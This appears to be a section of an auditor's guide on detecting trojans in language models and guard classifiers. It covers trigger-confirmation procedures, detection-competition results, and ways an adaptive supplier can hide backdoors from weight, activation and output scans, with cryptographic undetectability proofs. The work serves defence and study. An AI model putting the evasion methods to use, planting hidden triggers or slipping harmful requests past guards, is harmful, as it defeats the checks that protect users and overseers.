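When tested, Anthropic's linear probe separated harmless but unusual strings from normal prompts about as well as it separated real triggers. An auditor who uses a probe to screen candidate triggers should therefore include some harmless, unusual strings for comparison.

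### What a convincing find looks like

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* confirmed model 1's trigger with only a few prompts. Given just a three-by-three board, the model listed each cell's live neighbours and drew the next state. Both answers shown in the write-up are correct under the rules of the game. When the board was drawn with "X", or a valid board had "Solve this:" in front, the model only asked about the pattern. When model 2 was given one of the boards, it guessed that the user was trying to draw a shape.

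Here the payload itself provided much of the evidence, because a model is very unlikely to carry out nine correct neighbour counts by accident when the prompt doesn't ask for them. But a guard's payload is a single word that it also gives to every innocent request, so the evidence has to come almost entirely from controls.

A real trigger can also look too broad, because related words may set off the trojan too. Jane Street's warm-up model often produced the golden ratio in response to general mentions of pi, and the entrant who later solved model 1 found that questions about $e$ sometimes worked as well. So many prompts worked that the entrant doubted having found the trigger. Similarly, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off ToxScreen's Biden trojan in Llama-3.1-8B on up to 97% of prompts, with curvature ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor shouldn't dismiss a candidate just because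 related words also work. If the model is simply jailbreakable, unrelated words will work too.

### A confirmation procedure

For a guard made from the 8-billion-parameter base in the sample scope, these results suggest the following order.

1. Fix the decision rule before testing. Write down what counts as the payload, how many requests to use, which strings to compare and which results to discard as noise. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* shows how to make such a decision hard to revise: its organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before launch, which lets them prove later that they haven't changed it. A team can do the same by sending a hash of its rule to someone outside the project.
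2. Repeat the test on 100 fresh harmful requests. The requests used in the search are no good for this, because the winning candidate won partly by luck on them.
3. Change one detail at a time. Try the candidate at the start and end of the request, with different capitals and punctuation, and with each word removed in turn. This shows which part has the effect.
4. Test specificity with related strings and with about 50 unrelated strings of similar length and rarity.
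5. Replay everything on other models. The most useful is a guard made with the same training data from another developer's base. If both guards respond, the cause is probably a jailbreak or the shared training data.
6. Make a second guard from the suspect base, using different data that doesn't contain the candidate. If the effect returns, it probably comes from the base and not from one unlucky fine-tune.

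Jane Street gave its sibling models different trojans, so a prompt that worked on two of them was probably not a real trigger. But two base models from the same developer may share a trojan, so a prompt that works on both doesn't rule out a trojan in either.

The table shows invented results for two candidates, as the number of 100 fresh harmful requests that each guard labels "safe".

| Added text | Guard from the suspect base | Guard from another base |
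|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 |
| "marigold" | 88 | 5 |
| "Marigolds" | 60 | 4 |
| Other flowers, on average | 7 | 4 |
| Unrelated words, on average | 4 | 4 |
| "hypothetically" | 41 | 38 |

"Hypothetically" is a jailbreak, or at least a weakness that both guards share. "Marigold" has a large effect on only one guard, and the effect fades as the word changes. If the effect also appears in the second guard built from the suspect base, "marigold" meets the sample scope's rule for stopping the project, which requires at least 30 changed verdicts for the candidate string and no more than 5 for matched strings.

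The limit of 5 should apply to the average of the matched strings. If each of 50 strings has a true rate of 3% and the errors are independent, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will exceed 5 by chance. A team that noticed this problem halfway through would be tempted to change the rule to suit its result.

These tests cannot rule out a natural weakness that only the suspect base model has. To show that someone planted the behaviour, an auditor would need other evidence, such as poisoned documents in the training data. An earlier checkpoint without the behaviour would also help, but it would only narrow down when the behaviour appeared.

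### When the answer stays uncertain

A team can often decide whether to use the checkpoint without knowing whether someone planted the suspected trojan. A word that reliably makes a guard pass harmful requests is a vulnerability even if nobody planted it, because anyone who discovers it can use it. If "marigold" meets every test except proof of planting, the team should still reject the checkpoint. Proof of planting matters more for what the team does next, because a planted trojan casts doubt on everything else from the same supplier and suggests that the model may contain others.

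Weaker results are harder to interpret, such as when a candidate changes 15 verdicts in 100, or works in one guard but not the next. The sample scope's pause applies here, and the person named in the scope should set a date for ending the pause. Until then, the team can give the candidate and several random strings to someone who hasn't seen the earlier results, and ask which of them behave differently. If the answer is still unclear on that date and another base would work nearly as well, switching usually takes less work than continuing to investigate.

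A test that produces no output is also inconclusive. Many requests to Jane Street's third model stalled without processing a token, including the most promising prompt in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The entrant rightly counted that stall as neither a trigger nor a clean result.

Keeping the checkpoint and trying to cut out the suspected trojan would be a mistake. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning, which deletes parts of a network, on their trojaned models. Removing half of the attention heads reduced obedience to harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For the trojans that produce a negative tone, removing half of the structure lowered the success rate from 46% to about 26%. Removing 90% raised it to between 61% and 81% and reduced the models' knowledge to the level of guessing.

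If the team keeps the checkpoint, it should save every prompt and output from the investigation, tell the publisher what it found, and add the candidate and its close variants to the tests for every guard built from that base. The record should describe the candidate as unresolved. An auditor who later finds the same word by another method will then have two independent leads.

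## How often detectors succeed in competitions

Most of the success rates so far come from people who tested their detectors on models they had trained themselves. In a competition, the organisers train the models and keep the answers secret, so the detectors have to work on models that the entrants have never seen.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the largest series of such contests, TrojAI, in 2019. Its rounds ran from 2020 to the end of 2024, and Reese and colleagues completed the final report in January 2026. Most rounds used image classifiers and other small models. The last rounds used language models and led to some of the programme's best scores, but also to its most pessimistic conclusions.

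### How a TrojAI round worked

NIST trained a collection of clean and trojaned models for each round. It released some of them with labels for research teams to develop detectors with, and kept the rest on its own computers as test models. Teams submitted each detector as a container, a file that packages a program with everything it needs to run. NIST ran the detector on the test models without internet access and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could enter roughly every 12 hours, so in most rounds NIST also held back another set of models to check whether anyone had tuned a detector to the test models by trial and error.

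IARPA also sealed the models to stop teams from investigating them by hand, because it wanted software that could check a purchased model automatically. So the scores don't measure what a patient human auditor could find with the same tools.

NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a trojan gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it a 100% chance gets an infinite penalty. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities that the programme switched to AUROC, which depends only on whether trojaned models score higher than clean ones. A detector can therefore have a perfect AUROC even if nobody knows where to set the threshold for the next model, and an auditor with a single suspect model needs that threshold.

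The rounds used 19,264 models in total, about half of them trojaned. Only 194, or 1%, were language models.

### From image classifiers to text

In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and 2021, the best trigger-reconstruction methods scored AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. In the next five rounds, on text tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, the best scored 0.92 to 0.95. An auditor who has to choose a detector in advance can't count on choosing the best one. In the image round of February 2021, three teams' trigger-reconstruction methods scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

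Weight analysis and trigger reconstruction each did well in some later rounds. The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
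| Language models, April 2024 | None listed | 1.00 |

Detectors' results in the two object-detection rounds depended heavily on the test collection. The 2022 round used two model architectures and one dataset, which suited detectors trained on labelled models. The 2023 round varied both, and the linear weight classifier that had scored 0.96 did little better than guessing.

One team's weight-analysis detector also did worse on larger models when the dataset and the kind of trigger stayed the same. The team warns, however, that the models differed in other ways besides size.

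Trigger reconstruction was hard to scale for a different reason, its running time. In the 2022 object-detection round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, while existing scanners such as *Neural Cleanse* needed about 50 hours. A team from Purdue University reduced this to a few hundred seconds by running each search briefly and continuing only the most promising. Reese and colleagues describe trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially on the larger models in later years.

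Detectors built for one round often did poorly on models from another. The evaluators ran the detectors from each of three successive image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors for the middle round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and its last ones also did well on models from the oldest of the three rounds. All three rounds involved the same task, so the change between them was much smaller than moving to a new language model.

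### Natural trojans

Natural trojans, the shortcuts that a clean model learns by accident, caused many false alarms in TrojAI because a trigger search can find them as well as planted trojans. For example, if most of the cows in a model's training photographs stand on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and anyone who notices this can use grass as a trigger.

The Purdue team built a filter, Ex-Ray, for natural triggers. For example, a classifier might tell photographs of Alex from photographs of Brian, who differs from him only in the nose. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of hidden units whose values, when swapped between the two groups of photographs, also swap the classifications. Those units represent the ordinary difference between the classes. Ex-Ray then makes the same comparison between photographs of Alex with and without the candidate trigger. If the two sets of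 units largely overlap, the candidate works by making Alex look like Brian and is probably natural. Adding the filter improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 17–41%, 25% and 2–15%.

The same idea could be useful for a guard. A phrase such as "in my novel" might change a verdict to "safe" through the units that normally separate fiction from real threats, whereas "marigold" should not work through those units. The Purdue team tested Ex-Ray on image classifiers, so an auditor would first have to try it on guards with known trojans.

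There is very little evidence for language models. The final report has a chapter on natural trojans in language models, but the models in its experiments have planted ones. One experiment used two copies of a 9-billion-weight Gemma model, one that became condescending after the word "thick" and one that did so after "seriously". Each copy gave its own trigger more attention than a clean copy did, but the test used only five prompts per trigger. The researchers present this as groundwork for studying natural trojans, and the experiment doesn't show how common those are.

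### The language-model rounds

TrojAI's first language-model round, in April 2024, had 12 labelled models and 12 sealed ones. Its official name, "llm-pretrain", is misleading for anyone auditing a base checkpoint, because none of the trojans were planted during pretraining, which would have cost too much. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the models were copies of Llama 2 that NIST had fine-tuned to predict the next token.

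The trigger was a fixed phrase and the payload was a fixed reply. NIST accepted a trojaned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time and the model still scored above 0.38 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Four teams had an AUROC of 1.00 on the sealed models. One was the Purdue team, with BAIT, the payload search described earlier. The round had two versions, and BAIT, which the team had developed during the first, also scored 1.00 on the second at the first attempt and without any tuning. The research institute SRI International got the same score by looking for text that the model had memorised. For a sequence with a beginning $x$ and an ending $y$, its score is

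$$\text{MS}(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

$P(x,y)$ is the probability that the model writes the whole sequence, and $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ are the probabilities of the two parts separately. In an invented example, a model writes "New" with probability 0.001 and follows it with "York" 30% of the time, while "York" by itself has a probability of 0.0005. The score is $0.0003 \times \log 600$, or about 0.002. Suppose the model starts a trigger phrase equally often and completes it 90% of the time, and the ending by itself has a probability of one in 100 million. The score is about 0.016, more than eight times as high.

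Reese and colleagues list both methods under trigger inversion, but neither has to find an input that sets off the trojan. Both exploit the model's memorization of an unusual sequence, which was also the main weakness of the round. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and after fine-tuning, a model given "mercury" always continued with "laboratory thermometer". Reese and colleagues say this made the trojans very easy to detect.

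The perfect scores are also imprecise because they come from only 12 sealed models. If half of those models had trojans, a detector with a perfect score caught all six, but its true detection rate on such models could still be as low as about 61%. The detectors' probabilities were not very decisive, since BAIT's cross-entropy of 0.32 and SRI's of 0.28 correspond to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 75%.

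A later experiment showed how much the 95% rule had helped the detectors. From the many models NIST had trained but left out of the round, the evaluators chose 12 that had kept their general knowledge but had no trigger that worked 95% of the time. They then tested the four detectors that had earned perfect scores. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

Weak trojans are not always harder to detect. In a similar experiment with smaller question-answering models, most triggers had success scores between 0.1 and 0.4, yet the median detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05. The performance of the language-model detectors fell more, probably because they depended on strong memorisation.

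An attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If "marigold" got a harmful request past a guard only 30% of the time, an attacker who tried ten differently worded requests would succeed at least once 97% of the time, provided the attempts were independent. TrojAI's rules would have excluded a trojan that weak from the test.

NIST made the payload more realistic in the second language-model round, in October 2024, which had 11 labelled models and 136 sealed ones. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the model now answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a fictional product. It made up new advertisements to suit the question, so BAIT had no fixed reply to search for. The Purdue team writes that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds", but the tables of scores by method have no entry for October 2024. A score from that round would be more useful to an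 auditor than the perfect ones from April, because the round had many more sealed models and a more realistic payload.

A companion round asked teams to remove trojans from language models instead of detecting them. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack success rate it eliminated by the share of the MMLU score it preserved. Clean models automatically got full marks for the first part. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best average score was 0.52. The leaderboard's figures are consistent with a test set of 21 models, 9 of them clean. If that was the test set, leaving every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. After the best team's repairs, the triggers still worked 66% of the time.

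### The Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023

A separate contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, began with image classifiers in 2022. The organisers' paper, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describes five tracks over two rounds. In the first round, entrants could try to detect trojaned models, predict the class a trojan sent images to, reconstruct the trigger, or build hard-to-detect trojans.

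The data covered four tasks: recognising handwritten digits, two sets of small photographs, and German traffic signs. Each task had 250 labelled models, half of them trojaned, and every model started from different random weights. The linear weight classifier of Huster and colleagues gives some idea of how difficult detection was. On labelled models kept aside for testing, its AUROC was 0.87 for digits, 1.00 for both sets of photographs and 0.90 for traffic signs. When the weights were not sorted first, its AUROC was no better than guessing for digits (0.54) and traffic signs (0.44).

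In 2023 the contest moved to language models, and the task became harder. Entrants knew that the model had trojans and what their payloads were, and had to find the triggers. The contest page on CodaLab describes a development phase from July and a test phase from November, each with its own model. In the development phase, entrants could submit five times a day, and the organisers scored them on trojans not among the published examples.

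The two measures of success were the reverse-engineering attack success rate, which is how often a submitted string produced the payload, and recall, which is how well the submitted strings matched the triggers the organisers had planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that high recall was much harder to achieve than a high attack success rate. The best methods had a recall of about 0.16, comparable to that of random sentences resembling the published triggers.

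Entrants could make the models produce the payloads without learning much about how the attacker would do it. Similarly, an auditor who finds a string that makes a guard answer "safe" may not have found the attacker's trigger, and blocking that string would then leave the trigger working.

### Five poisoned chat models

The 2024 contest concerned a trojan that removes a chatbot's safety training. *Competition Report* (2024) describes five versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, which the organisers trained to be harmless and poisoned at the same time. Their dataset gave two answers to each question, one labelled as safer. In 25% of the examples, the organisers added a trigger to the question and reversed the labels. A reward model trained on this data learned to prefer harmful answers after the trigger, and the chatbot trained with that reward model learned the same preference.

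Reese and colleagues later studied one of this contest's models, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant. When they asked for help robbing a bank, its response discouraged them, but when they added the trigger to the end of the request, the response was enthusiastic agreement.

The organisers published 42,000 training examples and 500 validation examples, and kept 2,300 questions for the final test. For each model, entrants had to find a string that made its answers as harmful as possible, as judged by a reward model. The score depended on the string's effect, not its resemblance to the planted trigger, so an ordinary jailbreak could also score well.

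Entrants gained an advantage by comparing the five models. The models had the same starting point and similar training but different triggers, so a token that one model represented very differently from the others was a good candidate for part of its trigger. An auditor of a base checkpoint rarely has this advantage, because other models from the same developer may contain the same trojan. The poisoning rate was also far higher than an attacker could achieve through the web.

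### The results side by side

| Contest | Models | What entrants had | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, image classification, 2020–21 | 100 to 288 sealed models per round | 1,000 to 1,104 labelled models | Scoring trojaned models above clean ones | AUROC 0.91–0.93 with trigger reconstruction |
| TrojAI, text tasks, 2021–22 | 360 to 504 sealed models per round | 48 to 1,656 labelled models | The same | AUROC 0.92–0.95 with trigger reconstruction |
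| TrojAI, language models, April 2024 | 12 sealed models | 12 labelled models | The same | AUROC 1.00, from four teams |
| TrojAI, language models, October 2024 | 136 sealed models | 11 labelled models | The same | No score listed by method |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | 1,000 labelled models in four tasks | Labels for those models | Detecting trojaned models, in the main track | AUROC 0.87–1.00 for one weight classifier, outside the contest |
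| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 | One language model in each phase | The payloads and some example triggers | Matching the planted triggers | Recall of about 0.16 |
| Poisoned chat models, 2024 | Five, all trojaned | The models and 42,500 examples | Making answers as harmful as possible | A ranking by reward, not a detection rate |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless. Guessing achieves an AUROC of 0.5, while random sentences achieved a recall of about 0.16 in the 2023 contest. The metrics can also disagree about the same string. One that produced the payload every time but shared no words with the planted trigger would get a perfect score for attack success and zero for recall.

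TrojAI tested whether software could distinguish trojaned models from clean ones, but entrants in the 2023 and 2024 contests were told that the models had trojans. Those two contests therefore provide no false positive rate and no evidence about whether anyone would have suspected the models without being told.

### What a high score means for a new base

NIST warns on its leaderboard that the results apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate a detector's general quality. In TrojAI, the teams usually knew the architecture and the types of trigger and payload from the labelled models, whereas someone auditing a new base checkpoint knows only the architecture.

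Small choices by the attacker can greatly affect detection. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise when a trojan was active in models made for the April 2024 round. When the payload had always come directly after the trigger in training, the best probes had an average AUROC of 0.998. When it could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865. These probes had the advantage of training on examples with the trigger. Across the programme, detectors' accuracy held up fairly well when the architecture and source data changed, but it was extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the nature of the trigger, none of which an auditor can find out from a downloaded checkpoint.

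TrojAI's late work on detection with little or no labelled data is closer to an auditor's situation. One of the more successful methods trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and tested whether they differed from it suspiciously. This resembles the activation matching of Haselhorst and colleagues. Reese and colleagues describe such detection as practically important but theoretically very hard.

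Results from 2025 and 2026 have largely superseded those of the 2022 to 2024 contests, and they give less reason to expect detectors to succeed. BAIT, which had perfect results in April 2024, missed more than half of the trojans in one of the model families that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. The 2023 finding about triggers has held up better, since gradient-guided search also failed on ToxScreen and two of the three large models in the Jane Street puzzle remained unsolved.

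NIST released the labelled models from its contest rounds, and they are still useful for testing detectors. The team auditing the 8-billion-parameter base in the sample scope can add the trojaned language models from April 2024 to its known positives and use the clean ones to check for false alarms. It should also train a few models with triggers that work only a third of the time, because the official test left those out. If a scan finds the strong trojans but misses the weak ones, the team should record that limit in the audit.

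Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, which gives auditors a reason to use methods that rely on different signs of a trojan. They recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use, and that they combine this testing with provenance checks, input and output filtering, and monitoring after deployment. This combination is weaker if the filters and monitors are built from the suspect base model.

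## Testing detectors against an attacker who knows them

Nearly all the detection rates so far were measured on trojans that nobody had tried to hide from the detector being tested. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and trains the trojan to escape it. A malicious supplier is well placed to do this, and can run any published detector on the model before releasing it.

### Why an ordinary detection rate doesn't carry over

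An ordinary detection rate is an average over the trojans that researchers happened to build. If $d(T)$ is the chance that a detector flags trojan $T$, and $P$ is the researchers' collection, then

$$\text{ordinary rate} = \text{mean}_{T \in P}\ d(T), \qquad \text{adaptive rate} = \min_{T \in A}\ d(T)$$

where $A$ contains every trojan that the attacker could build and that would still work. Suppose a detector flags 95 of 100 test models, and the five it misses all have triggers based on writing style. An attacker who reads the paper will choose a writing style, and the detection rate against that attacker is close to zero.

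An attacker who can run the detector may be able to evade it without understanding how it works. If the detector flags 90% of a supplier's trojaned models, the supplier can train ten, scan them all and publish one that passes. There is about a 65% chance that at least one will pass, if the results are independent.

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Evaluators should test trojan detectors under the same assumption.

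### The evasion contest of 2022

One track of *The Trojan Detection Challenge* asked entrants to build trojans that detectors would miss. Each entry consisted of 200 small networks for recognising handwritten digits, and every trojan had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on each entry and recorded the highest AUROC. It was 0.94 for ordinary trojans, 0.74 for the organisers' evasive ones and 0.49 for the winning entry.

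The scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, and a detector that is wrong more often than chance becomes useful when someone reverses its answers. The result for MNTD, the remaining detector, is more convincing. MNTD learns from labelled networks, and the winning entries reduced its performance to chance even though the organisers had trained it on trojans from the entry being tested.

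For the final round, the organisers made new networks with the runner-up's method. Three well-known detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on them, but two teams reached 1.00 with new detectors. One of these was a classifier that took the networks' weights as input. Training such a classifier requires labelled examples, which an auditor would rarely have.

A supplier can't change a checkpoint that an auditor has already downloaded, so the auditor can scan it again whenever a better detector appears, although a trojan may cause harm before then.

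### Hiding from a weight scan

Khilar's weight statistic revealed part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models. Khilar also tried to defeat the statistic. When the trojan was kept out of only some of the scanned layers, the statistic still revealed the trigger in 12 of 14 models. When its trace was removed from all the scanned layers, the statistic revealed the trigger in none of 16.

Khilar made those 16 models using two methods, eight with each. With the first method, the evasion had no downside for the attacker, and the trojan still worked every time. With the second, the evasion destroyed four of the eight trojans. In discussing limitations, Khilar calls the evasion a coin flip for the attacker, but that applies only to the second method, which no attacker has a reason to choose.

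Another attacker targeted the statistic itself, using two trigger phrases and four attack strengths. The scan failed to identify either phrase at any strength. The trojan still worked 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%.

The weights of all eight of these models still contained evidence of the trigger. In each model, the trigger ranked first at one of the places Khilar scanned, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and the scan reports only the highest-scoring token overall. According to Khilar, listing the top token from each place would have caught all eight. That is not yet a defence, because nobody has measured how often clean models would produce equally suspicious lists.

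Other repairs did worse. Scanning more layers recovered nothing from the models whose early layers had been cleaned up, because noisier layers outscored the ones that still had the trace. Rescaling each layer's score by the highest score a clean model produced there cut the success rate on ordinary trojans from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. Khilar also tried using the suspect model's weights to choose which layers to read, but this let the attacker influence which layers the scan read.

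These scores measure how often the scan identified the trigger. Khilar reports that a simpler yes-or-no test flagged every trojan in the paper, but gives no separate figures for the two attackers who defeated the scan.

### Evasions that fool different detectors

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested evasions against three comparisons between a suspect model and its clean base: weights, activations and output probabilities. The table shows results for the trojan that makes a model mention whales after a trigger string. Each number is the best rank of any whale-related word out of 72,558. The weight and activation comparisons use the J++-lens. The last column has two numbers because the researchers hid the trace in the weights in two ways.

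| What the auditor compares | Ordinary trojan | Trace on ordinary text removed | Trace in the weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1 | About 8,600 | 1 and 1 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |

No method resisted both kinds of evasion. Output and activation comparisons run on text without the trigger, so they depend on the trojan slightly changing the model's ordinary behaviour. They detect little if an attacker removes that change. Weight comparison doesn't need the change, but it can fail even when the trojaned model's behaviour stays the same. One of the two hidden versions computed exactly the same function as the original trojaned model. Both hidden versions still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and on no more than 1% of others.

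The researchers gave the attacker a generous advantage in removing the trace on ordinary text by revealing which words the test would score. Other words related to the payload may therefore have remained visible. The researchers tried the weight evasions only on this trojan.

### When hiding weakens the trojan

Haselhorst and colleagues tested activation matching against an attacker who knows about it and tries to remove the gap between suspect and reference on prompts without the trigger. They tried two versions of the attack on the Harry Potter trojan. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the trojan worked, then the rank of the Harry Potter group among the 518 groups.

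| Strength of attack | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, rank 1 | 100%, rank 1 |
| Low | 43%, rank 9 | 48%, rank 31 |
| Medium | 44%, rank 14 | 31%, rank 22 |
| High | 35%, rank 16 | 13%, rank 86 |

The attack badly damaged the trojan, and Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the hidden behaviour. But the attack also weakened the signal. With the low-strength broad attack, an auditor who read only the top 30 groups would have missed the trojan, which still worked on almost half of triggered prompts.

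Someone trying to get one harmful request past a guard might accept that trade and keep trying. Failed attempts would probably leave flagged requests in the logs, so monitoring could still catch the attacker. The evasive trojans also misfired on up to 13% of the prompts that should not have triggered them, which ordinary testing might reveal. The researchers call this analysis preliminary because they tried only one trojan.

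Hughes and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they tried to plant low-trace trojans, which are meant to leave a model's activations and outputs almost unchanged unless the trigger is present. Low-trace trojans designed to suppress refusals worked on about 9% of triggered prompts, compared with 39% for ordinary trojans trained with the same amount of poisoned data. They suggest that a model cannot easily learn to stop refusing while its internal representations stay so close to the original model's.

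Trojans that make the model's tone negative were easier to hide. Excluding those in the 8-billion-weight models, they took effect on about 68% of triggered prompts and 3% of others. In the 8-billion-weight models, the training destroyed both the trojans and much of the models' general ability. Their score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from about 78% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. A determined supplier might avoid this failure by looking for better training settings, since the researchers used ones that had worked on smaller models.

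Hughes and colleagues report no detector results for the low-trace trojans, so it is unclear whether the ones that worked are hard to find. They also did not try a false "safe" verdict.

### What cryptography says about undetectable trojans

These experiments all tested particular detectors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trojan can escape every practical detector. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

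They call a trojan undetectable if no efficient detector $D$ can tell the trojaned model from one that the supplier trained honestly:

$$\Pr[D(\text{trojaned}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{clean}) = 1] \approx 0$$

Here $D = 1$ means the detector flags the model. The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false positive rate, so under this definition every efficient detector does barely better than guessing.

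Their black-box result covers auditors who can query the model but not inspect its weights. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist. In a signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The trojaned model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and changes its answer only if it does. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the trojan. The construction works for any classifier, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. However, an auditor who has the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

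In the white-box result, the auditor has all the weights and the training data, but the result applies only to certain simple networks. One kind uses a fixed set of random features, and another has a single hidden layer of random units. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training method, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. To detect the tampering, an auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers or statisticians believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

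Later work covers more kinds of network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that some trojans would escape even an auditor with unlimited computing power if the network's first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input. According to Khilar's review of this research, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the weaker guarantee, which holds only against auditors with limited computing power, to pretrained image models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) says that the 2022 proofs do not apply directly to networks with ordinary trained weights and offers undetectability there as a conjecture.

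Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024. Their work concerns obfuscated networks, which a supplier has rewritten to conceal how they compute their answers. An auditor normally receives a base checkpoint with a standard architecture and readable weights, and could reasonably reject an obfuscated one.

### How far the impossibility results reach

An undetectable trojan may be hard to build into a useful model. The theorems show what a supplier could do in the worst case, often with a network designed for the proof, but a real supplier would also have to produce a language model good enough for people to download. The evidence on how hard this is is mixed, since hiding from activation matching damaged the trojan, while hiding from Khilar's scan had no downside.

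An attacker who can only poison training data is also more limited. Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that planting a trojan this way means teaching the model to recognise its trigger. If an attacker does this with $m$ examples, labelled as triggered or not, a defender with $m$ similar examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. The attacker therefore can't use examples to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples.

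Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This helps a defender who has collected triggered prompts after an incident, but an auditor looking for an unknown trojan has no such prompts. It also doesn't cover a supplier who writes a trojan directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in a 2024 construction that Kaneko cites. The result is therefore better evidence about someone who poisons web pages than about a malicious supplier.

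Some kinds of model are provably defendable when the defender has a particular input to judge. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a trojaned function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but disagrees with it on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
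4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is, as the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. $\Theta$ omits a constant factor. If VC is 1,000 and the trojan affects one input in a million, the product of VC and the fraction of inputs affected is 0.001, and the defender should nearly always win. If the trojan affects one input in a hundred, the product is 10, and the formula gives no guarantee better than chance.

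The defender wins by using random examples of the function to predict what its output should be on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the majority prediction. If that differs from the function's actual output, the input is probably a trigger.

A real defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. For decision trees of reasonable size with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. For general circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic tools exist. A large language model is much more like a general circuit than a small decision tree, so the positive results offer its auditor little reassurance. The game also requires the trigger to be picked at random, but a real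 attacker can choose it. The results apply to monitoring a model in use rather than auditing it beforehand, because the defender has to receive the suspicious input.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

A defender can sometimes get correct answers from a trojaned model without detecting the trojan. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for problems whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure.

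Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but a trojaned model outputs 50 when the input is 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, such as 12, and runs the model on 12 and on 19 (7 + 12) instead. The outputs are 36 and 57, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The attacker can't predict the random number, so these inputs are very unlikely to hit a rare trigger. Repeating the process and taking the most common result deals with occasional errors.

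The method depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control, so the user doesn't need to inspect the model. No one knows of a comparable structure for judging whether a request is harmful. A guard could try something similar by judging several paraphrases of each request. This might defeat the trigger "marigold", but a trigger based on meaning would survive the paraphrasing.

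Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse a related defence that adds random noise to each input. The defence works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters an input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the trojan to withstand it.

### What combining detectors gains

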